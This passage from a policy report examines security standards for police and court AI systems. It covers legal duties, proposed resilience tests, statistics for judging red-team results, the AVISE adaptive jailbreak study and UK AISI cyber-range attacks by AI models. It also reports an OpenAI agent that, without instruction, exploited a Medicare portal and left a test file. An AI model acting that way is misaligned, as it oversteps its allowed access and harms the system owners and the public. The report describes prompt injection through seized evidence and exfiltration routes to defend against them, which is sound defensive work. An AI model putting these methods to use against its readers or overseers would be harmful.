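
### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk police and court systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. They cover some police uses of live face recognition and the creation of face databases by indiscriminately scraping the web or camera footage, but they aren't security rules.

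Older systems may have even longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gives suppliers and public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into line, unless they change the design significantly before then. A force that buys a face-search product in early 2027 might therefore use it for more than three years before Article 15 applies. The force can avoid this by putting Article 15's requirements in the contract.

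Suppliers also need to know how much resilience is enough. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for a cybersecurity standard, the draft prEN 18282. The European Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025. After long delays, the two bodies adopted a faster procedure in October 2025 and aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

Following the standard will be voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a supplier that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The quality of its tests will matter more than the short list in Article 15. If the standard lets suppliers choose which attacks to test against, a face-search company could test only against faint digital noise and leave out printed patches.

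### Britain's mix of law and guidance

British police must follow Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which put the EU directive into UK law and remained in force after Brexit. Its duties on security, logging and breach notification are largely the same as the directive's, including the 72-hour limit for reporting breaches. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the logging requirement to record an officer's justification for consulting or disclosing data.

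There is a reasonable argument for that change, since officers can enter false reasons, as the police chief in Kansas did. But a false reason can later be used as evidence against the officer. A force can still require officers to enter a reason, and would be wise to do so for face and license plate searches.

Forces and suppliers that connect to national police systems also have to follow a shared security policy for policing. The policy is binding because it is part of the terms of access, much like the FBI's. The College of Policing's professional guidance covers live facial recognition and data-driven technology. Officers have to take it into account but can depart from it for a good reason. Chief constables have separately endorsed a covenant on using AI, which says systems should be lawful, transparent and robust, among other things, but doesn't set a test for robustness.

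The UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The European standards institute ETSI developed it into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Although EN 304 223 is a European standard, following it doesn't bring the legal advantage that following a standard cited under the AI Act would.

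EN 304 223 is much more specific about AI than the binding rules. Under the standard, developers and operators should consider data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference when they assess threats, and should design systems that can withstand adversarial attacks. The code lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Developers should also keep an audit trail that includes changes to prompts, and publish hashes of model components so that buyers can check them. The simplest way for a police buyer to make the standard binding is to write it into a contract. The buyer would still have to specify how well the system must perform, because the standard doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

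### Other voluntary guidance

In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of AI security overlays, which adapt an existing catalogue of controls to particular uses. The planned overlays cover generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI development. The FBI followed the same catalogue when it rewrote its policy, so it could adopt an overlay without redesigning its rules. American police can treat the overlays as advice until the FBI or another authority adopts them.

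INTERPOL and UNICRI, a United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, publish a toolkit for police forces that want to use AI. It includes principles, a readiness assessment and a risk questionnaire. It helps a small force that has never bought an AI system ask about accuracy, safety and human control before spending any money. But it is a guide to planning and governance, and a completed questionnaire can't show whether a product resists a planted message.

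UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, which address judges and court administrators, include information security among their principles and stress that a human must remain responsible for decisions. A court could use them to set rules for which documents staff may put into a chatbot. The guidelines aren't binding, and they wouldn't have required the Connecticut court to check a filing for white text.

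### Which attacks the texts cover

In the table below, "explicit" means a text names the attack or requires protection against the specific result, "general" means only a broad duty applies, and "not covered" means even the broad duties don't clearly apply. The AI Act column covers only Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems. EN 304 223 is voluntary, so its entries apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. Some of the classifications are judgements, and a court or regulator might decide differently.

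| Attack or failure | CJIS Security Policy | Law Enforcement Directive | AI Act | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login with a stolen password | Explicit | Explicit | General | General |
| Answers from files the user may not see | General | Explicit | General | General |
| Membership inference and extraction of training data | General | General | Explicit | Explicit |
| Inversion of face templates or text embeddings | General | General | Explicit | Explicit |
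| Evasion of face search or image analysis | Not covered | Not covered | Explicit | Explicit |
| Poisoned training data | General | General | Explicit | Explicit |
| False entry in a gallery by an intruder | General | Explicit | General | General |
| Evidence-borne prompt injection | General | General | General | General; named as a risk |
| Unauthorised change to a police record | Explicit | Explicit | General | General |
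| Loss of service | Explicit; grace period to September 2027 | Explicit | General | Explicit |

The FBI's policy and the directive are strongest on access and stored records, where most of the known breaches occurred. Neither clearly covers evasion, such as altering a photograph to fool a face search, because this can be done without gaining access to data or changing a stored record. The three binding texts cover prompt injection only in general terms, although attackers have already tried it in court filings and against malware analysts.

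### Whether general duties are enough

General duties can apply to techniques that didn't exist when the law was written. The directive's rule on access restrictions, for example, covers a case-file assistant that didn't exist in 2016. The AI Act's list, by contrast, omits prompt injection and will be several years old when it first applies to police systems. A law that required defences against only four named attacks would give suppliers less reason to prepare for others.

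The FBI deliberately chose general controls. According to its policy, focusing on data and services lets agencies change technologies while keeping the same protection. General controls also suit small police departments, which couldn't rewrite their procedures every time researchers published a new attack.

An auditor can't easily show that an agency has failed a general duty. The auditor can check specific requirements, such as whether the agency installed a critical update within 15 days or uses a 256-bit encryption key. But if the duty is to validate inputs, a vendor can point to a filter on a web form and claim to comply. The policy doesn't require anyone to plant a message on a test phone and see how the assistant responds.

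General duties also leave much of the decision to the party with the least information. A police department buying an assistant may not know that text can be recovered from the assistant's index. The vendor knows how it built the index but benefits from a narrow reading of the rules. After a leak, a court or regulator might decide that the department should have encrypted the index, which would clarify the law for other departments but would not protect the witness whose information had already leaked.

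It makes sense to keep general duties in law and put specific tests in a document that experts can update more often. The EU is attempting this with its harmonised standard. In the United States, police agencies can use an official form to ask the FBI's advisory board for a new requirement, but audits may not check it until years after the board approves it. Version 6.0 of the FBI's CJIS Security Policy came out in December 2024 and will not reach Texas audits until April 2027 at the earliest. At that pace, Texas audits would not cover a new rule on prompt injection until more than two years after the board approved it.

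## What a testable resilience standard would demand

General duties are hard for an auditor to enforce. A useful standard would specify results an auditor can observe, the evidence the agency must keep and the person accountable for a failure.

The table lists nine such requirements. "Published" means researchers or public bodies have proposed the measure or something close to it. "Inferred" means the measure follows from known attacks and breaches, though others may have had the same idea. All the numbers are inferred and open to argument.

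| Requirement | Test | Evidence to keep | Person responsible | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case isolation: an assistant uses only files the user may open | Ask 3,000 questions about invented cases closed to the user; none may retrieve a forbidden passage | Questions, permissions, retrieved passages | Records manager | Published test, inferred number |
| Limits on queries and bulk export | Try to export a collection and to look up one invented person repeatedly; the export must stop and both must raise an alert within a day | Limits, alerts, overrides | Head of the unit that owns the data | Inferred |
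| No outbound channel for a model that reads evidence | Try to reach an outside test server from the model's environment; nothing may arrive | Network rules, test server's log | Head of IT | Published measure, inferred test |
| Write control over galleries and indexes | Try to add a false face with one login; the software must refuse until someone else approves | Both approvals, source of every entry | Gallery manager | Source records published, the rest inferred |
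| Robustness under adaptive attack | Give independent testers who know the defences a fixed budget to cause a named harm | Every attempt, and accuracy on ordinary cases | Supplier's head of security | Published method, inferred limits |
| Traceability of each AI finding | Pick statements at random and open the source of each; count what the tool omits from a test phone | Original answer, model and prompt versions, items received | Head of the forensic laboratory | Inferred, partly required by law |
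| Manual fallback | Switch off the platform unannounced; staff must open a chosen case within an hour | Times, restored backups | Duty commander | Published measure, inferred time |
| Supplier duties | Stage an incident at the supplier and time its warning | Contract, list of subcontractors, independent test reports | Contract manager | Published |
| Notice to courts and the defence | Stage a corrupted record; the agency must list the affected cases within 72 hours | Case list, decisions, notices | Senior prosecutor | Inferred |

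### Keeping data inside the case

*Securing the Agent* already provides most of the isolation test, in which invented departments ask questions about each other's documents. A police version should add a statement sealed by a judge an hour earlier and a detective who left the team that morning, to check how quickly the index updates its permissions. A system should fail if it returns even one forbidden passage. This rule is strict, but a permission check is ordinary software, so an engineer can find and fix the cause of each leak.

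To keep links between cases visible, the standard can treat telling users that another team holds a match as a separate function with its own permission and log.

A daily limit on searches would slow down anyone copying a whole collection, but it wouldn't have stopped the Kansas police chief who followed his former girlfriend, because his 228 searches over about four months averaged fewer than two a day. The software should also count how often one user looks up the same person or car, and send the count to someone who doesn't report to that user. If a murder team needs thousands of searches in a weekend, a supervisor can lift the limit for that case, provided the log records who lifted it and when it returns.

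Willison's account of EchoLeak shows why every outbound channel should be closed. To test this, an assessor should replace the model with a small program that tries each way out, including web requests, email and images on the answer screen. If nothing gets out, those routes are closed whatever a suspect writes. Planting an instruction and watching for a leak is a weaker test, because the model may simply have ignored that particular instruction.

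### Tracing an error to the cases it affected

After the gallery test, the assessor can have the false face approved, wait a week and ask the force to list every search that returned it. Some forces may find this harder than keeping the face out of the gallery, because their logs would have to record the candidates each search returned as well as the probe image.

In an index of seized messages, where two-person approval is unsuitable, each passage should carry its source, and the AI system's answers should display it. A detective can then see, for example, that a claim about a laboratory correction came from a note on the suspect's own phone.

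Links to sources can't reveal what a tool has left out. To test for omissions, the assessor needs a phone with known content, such as 40,000 harmless messages and 20 incriminating ones, with instructions to the tool planted among them. The assessor then counts how many of the 20 incriminating messages the tool reports.

When an agency finds a false face or an altered record, it should tell the court and both sides in every case that relied on it. Deciding how much doubt should trigger notice is harder. Proof of tampering may take months, but judges will soon ignore notices from an agency that reports every alert. A workable trigger might be when the agency can no longer show from its logs that a record used in a case is unchanged. The prosecutor should help decide, because the agency has a reason to keep quiet about its own failure. If notice would expose an informant, a judge could approve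 a delay.

Suppliers may resist letting defence experts examine a tool, on the grounds that details of its safeguards would reach criminals. But a safeguard that works only while it is secret would fail the adaptive test anyway. It is reasonable to withhold the exact wording of the planted test messages, because a supplier could train its product to pass them and a suspect could write around them. The defence can do without that wording, but it needs to know which version the police used, what the logs recorded in its client's case and how often the tool failed its tests. It should also be able to run its own material through the same version, under a court order if necessary.

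### Working without the platform

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that organisations should be able to isolate and recover compromised systems while maintaining critical services. Mark43 has a commercial interest because it sells police software, but its suggestion to ask suppliers for two figures is a good one. The recovery time objective is how long users will wait for the service to return, and the recovery point objective is how much recent data they may lose.

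Recovery time limits should come from legal deadlines. Where police must charge or release a suspect within 24 hours, a two-day recovery fails the standard. The outage exercise must be unannounced, because staff who know the date can print the files they need. A one-hour outage also tests very little of what happened in Dallas, where full recovery took more than five weeks. Once a year, the agency should restore a backup from before a simulated break-in and show that staff can find and re-enter the work done since that backup.

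### What a clean result proves

Language models and image systems don't behave identically every time, so an assessor has to test them many times. Suppose each attack attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. After n failures, the 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that would produce such a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

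p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300 this gives about 1 percent. An attacker who makes m attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If each attack attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A system this vulnerable can still pass 300 tests without a failure.

| Clean attempts in the test | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, at that bound |
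|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 39% |
| 29,200 | 0.010% | 5% |

Limiting an attacker's attempts is usually easier than running 29,200 tests. If the software locks an account after five suspicious queries, an attack that works 1 percent of the time on each attempt has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding before the lockout. This helps against someone with a stolen login, but not against a suspect, who can put as many notes on his own phone as he likes.

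A claimed attack success rate "below 1 percent" means little until the supplier says how many attempts the attacker gets and which harm the rate measures. One answer that reveals an informant is a disaster, while one harmless message labelled suspicious takes a detective a minute to check. A suspect who wants to hide a single message about a gun gains nothing from 499 notes that hide other messages. A standard should therefore set a separate limit for each harm.

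Assessors must also see every test run. If the true success rate of attacks is 1 percent, a product has about a 5 percent chance of withstanding all 300 attempts in a test. A supplier that repeats the whole test ten times has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one result with no successful attacks, which it could then submit as its only result.

Suppliers can fairly object that a test allowing no successful attempts will often fail a good product. If the true success rate against a product is 0.1 percent, ten times better than the limit, it would still fail a test of 300 attempts about a quarter of the time. A test of 473 attempts that allows one success gives the same 1 percent bound, but would fail that product only about 8 percent of the time. The supplier and assessor have to agree before testing starts on how many successes to allow.

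### Attackers who learn from failure

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attacks on AI systems seldom are. Suppose an assessor tries 30 planted messages ten times each. If success depends entirely on the wording, the 300 attempts amount to only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent.

An adaptive attacker also improves over repeated attempts. If he has a 1 percent chance of success on each of his first ten attempts, 5 percent on each of the next ten and 20 percent on each of the ten after that, he has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If his chance stayed at 1 percent for all thirty attempts, that figure would be only 26 percent.

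*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) measured how much an attack gains from adapting modestly to the target's replies. It tested nine language models with 25 conversations each, in which a supposed teacher, lawyer or worried friend claims to want to prevent a crime and gradually asks how someone would commit it. The models gave usable criminal instructions in 8 percent of conversations when the messages followed a fixed script, and in 48 percent when a small language model adjusted each message to the target's last reply. (These figures are from the paper's tables; its text gives 7 and 47 percent.) The small model only kept each conversation on course and learned nothing from one conversation to the next, so a determined person might do better.

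An assessor needs a statement of the attacker's knowledge and budget in such a test, for example that three specialists with the product's documentation and a working copy spent two weeks trying to make it omit a message, and failed. Each team then counts as one independent trial, however many attempts it makes. If five separate teams all fail, the upper bound on the next team's chance of success is still 45 percent. An adaptive test is therefore more useful for the weaknesses it finds than for the percentage it produces, and the fixed tests are still worth running because an agency can repeat them after every update.

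### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

The standard needs to set a minimum accuracy on ordinary cases alongside each limit on successful attacks. Otherwise, a triage tool could pass a test of whether attacks can hide messages from detectives by labeling every message suspicious, which would make it useless.

Robust training can cause more errors than it prevents. If it lowered the accuracy of New York's face search by as much as it lowered that of Madry's model (7.9 percentage points), the roughly 26,000 analyses a year would produce about 2,050 more errors. If one probe image in 1,000 had been altered, the defence could help with at most 26 of those analyses. Face search is a different task and the real loss might be much smaller, but the standard should still let the supplier meet the limit in other ways, such as adding a second recogniser or having an examiner check the original scene.

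### Choosing an evaluation framework

AVISE is an open-source framework for building automated attack tests, and the conversations about crime were its demonstration. Police can't tell from the results whether a model leaks case files or follows instructions in a message on a seized phone. Because the software is modular, someone could add tests for both and reuse its reporting and statistics.

An automated judge can also mislead. In AVISE, a language model decided whether the attack had succeeded in each conversation, and the researchers then checked its verdicts by hand. With fixed scripts, the judge reported success in about a quarter of conversations, roughly three times the true number. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, the judge's verdicts suggested that adapting the attack lowered its success rate from 52 to 40 percent, but the manual check showed a rise from 8 to 24 percent. People should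 therefore read at least a sample of the results. Where possible, the test should use an outcome that needs no judge, such as whether a forbidden passage reached the model.

Twenty-five conversations are also too few to set a pass mark. The best model by the judge's count failed two of them, and Lempinen and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 2 to 25 percent for its true failure rate. The suggested minimum in their software is 100 runs. They also warn that the field has no standard criteria for when an AI system is secure enough, and the police cannot get that answer from a framework.

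Lempinen and colleagues compare their software with older tools. Garak, a scanner for language models, relies heavily on fixed attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox handles images and other data but needs expert users. The table also includes AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, and two procedures for examining a purchase rather than attacking a model.

| Framework | What it examines | Use in a police standard | Main limit |
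|---|---|---|---|
| AVISE | Language models, with adaptive conversations | Shell for police-specific attack tests | Published test covers criminal advice only |
| Garak | Language models, mostly with fixed attacks | Quick check after an update | Easy for a supplier to prepare for |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Image and other models | Altered probe images | Needs a specialist |
| AgentDojo | Agents' actions when documents contain planted text | Outbound data and forbidden tool calls | Doesn't measure omissions from a summary |
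| Council on Criminal Justice framework | An agency's decision to buy and use AI | Deciding which tools need independent tests | Supplies no attack test |
| Texas cloud assessment | Compliance of a cloud product with the FBI's rules | Refusing access before approval | FBI rules have no test for planted text |

The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) tells American justice agencies to require independent validation rather than rely only on vendors' claims, especially where an error could lead to wrongful detention. The framework mainly covers purpose-built products bought through formal procurement, according to the council's *National Task Force Releases New Framework*. That leaves out the public chatbot through which a child protection worker in Victoria exposed a case.

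In August 2026 IJIS, an American justice-technology non-profit, published a method for judging the security evidence that cloud software suppliers provide. Agencies need such a method because suppliers typically offer a certificate instead of test results. ISACA's *Five Key Considerations for Avoiding Complacency in Third Party Security Management* warns against accepting common security certificates instead of reviewing the supplier. Even a genuine certificate for a company's offices and staff procedures may not show whether its assistant mixes up two cases. A buyer should ask which product version the evidence covers, who paid for the test, what the testers were allowed to attack and what they found.

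A force of 20 officers can't pay for all this alone. Most of the expense is in testing the product, which is largely the same for every customer, so a state or national body could test it once and share the results. Texas already has part of such a system. According to Texas DPS's *SaaS Assessment Questionnaire* (2024), an agency must receive a notice of compliance from state analysts before it puts criminal justice information into a cloud product. The force would still have to test what differs locally, such as its permissions, network and fallback. Software can run 3,000 isolation questions overnight at ten seconds each, and AVISE ran on two 16-gigabyte graphics processors. Interpreting the results takes more skill than running the tests, and the Council on Criminal Justice leaves open who should provide that help. A force too small even for the local tests should probably share a larger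 neighbour's system.

### Break-ins carried out by AI agents

The FBI requires monthly scans and sets a 15-day limit for critical repairs. A critical fault that appears the day after a scan can therefore stay open for about 45 days without breaking either rule. Tests published in December 2026 suggest that this is far too long.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes attacks by OpenAI models on a simulated company network that AISI built. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulation, The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with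 three of ten for the earlier version. These results alone are weak evidence of progress, because a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally capable.

The Zero Energy result is much clearer. This network had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This result puts Astra's true success rate on that network above about 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

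Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login to the company's Windows systems. It had to recover the password hash of an administrator in the research division without being told how. It formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired its own tools. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so an attacker could fit about 70 consecutive runs into the 45 days that the FBI's rules allow for fixing a fault.

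The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no person was watching the network, and one Windows protection was disabled because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today or evade a capable security team. But many small police forces have no such team, so the lack of defenders makes the test more realistic for them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results a lower bound on the models' abilities. It also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry.

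An AI agent has already entered a government system without anyone telling it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one agency. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found that the portal's public reporting page would pass instructions to the server without requiring an account or password. The agent read parts of program files and settings and left a small test file behind.

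The portal held only aggregate statistics, so the harm was limited, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the government's systems didn't detect the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August but didn't tell the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, when it sent an email at 2.42 am to an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the fault on 15 September. In 2024, ANAO, Australia's national audit office, had found that the agency's arrangements for responding to and recovering from such incidents were only partly effective.

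Accounts differ on whether an agent also entered a crime database. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that contact with the New South Wales crime statistics bureau appeared normal and involved only public information. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the state's premier said an agent had accessed a research database there. Marles and the premier may have been describing different events. Neither account mentions investigation files.

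Monthly scanning isn't enough against this kind of attacker. The NCSC now advises organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, and to disconnect old systems they can't scan, update or monitor properly. The Medicare portal was one such system. But faster scanning still finds only known faults, and the models in AISI's test devised new techniques, so police also need staff or a monitoring service to detect intruders who get in through unknown faults.

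An assessor can connect a harmless computer with a known fault to the network and time how long the agency takes to find and isolate it. A limit of 24 hours seems reasonable for anything reachable from the internet. The assessor can also have a testing team, or an AI agent confined to a copy of the network, behave like an intruder, and measure the time until the first alert. Because a rushed update could break forensic software or change its results, the agency can disconnect the affected system first and install the update once the laboratory has checked it.

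A police force can meet these requirements without buying the newest AI. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Australian government has told its agencies to fix long-neglected security basics first, even though attacks that once took days now take hours.

The Medicare delay also shows that a contract should require the supplier to warn a named person within a fixed number of hours, by telephone as well as email. An Australian government review recommended requiring AI companies to report incidents within set deadlines, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The government has accepted the review, but its announcement, which Infobae covered, gave no deadlines or penalties. OpenAI says it now monitors its models live during tests, and that this let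 it warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. A police force can test its own response by sending a staged warning to its public contact address in the middle of the night and timing the reply.

### Certificates that go out of date

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved through 2026, but a model solved it the first time the institute used it. The NCSC has since advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports. A three-year certificate for a police AI system would therefore offer little assurance by its second year.

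Products also change after they are tested. At a police chiefs' conference in 2025, the legal adviser Don Zoufal urged agencies to cover AI in every new technology contract, because a product bought without AI may gain it later (Gov1's *IACP 2025 Quick Take*). A certificate should name the model, the built-in prompt, the connected tools and the permissions. It should lapse after a year, or sooner if any of these changes in a way that could affect a test. Suppliers that update often can automate the fixed tests and run them before each release, leaving the slow adaptive test for major changes. A supplier that replaces the model without telling its customers can't hold a meaningful certificate.

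### Functions that cannot pass

An assessor should judge each function separately, so that a force can switch off one and keep the rest. A phone-analysis platform might pass the tests for transcription and keyword search but omit several of the 20 incriminating messages. The force could then use the model to suggest what to read first, but not to exclude messages from review. An agent that searches the web for names found in evidence can't pass the outbound test, because it has to send those names out to work. The force can have a person approve each query in a separate system, or do without the function.

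A detective who reads 40,000 messages without the tool gets tired and misses things, so the assessor should give the same test phone to detectives working by hand. If they miss four of the 20 messages and the tool misses two, rejecting the tool could make investigations worse. The comparison still favours the tool unfairly, because planted text makes it miss the messages the suspect chose, whereas a detective's mistakes are more or less random. A force with such a result could reasonably use the tool alongside keyword search, but it shouldn't tell a court that a phone contains nothing relevant when only the tool has read it.
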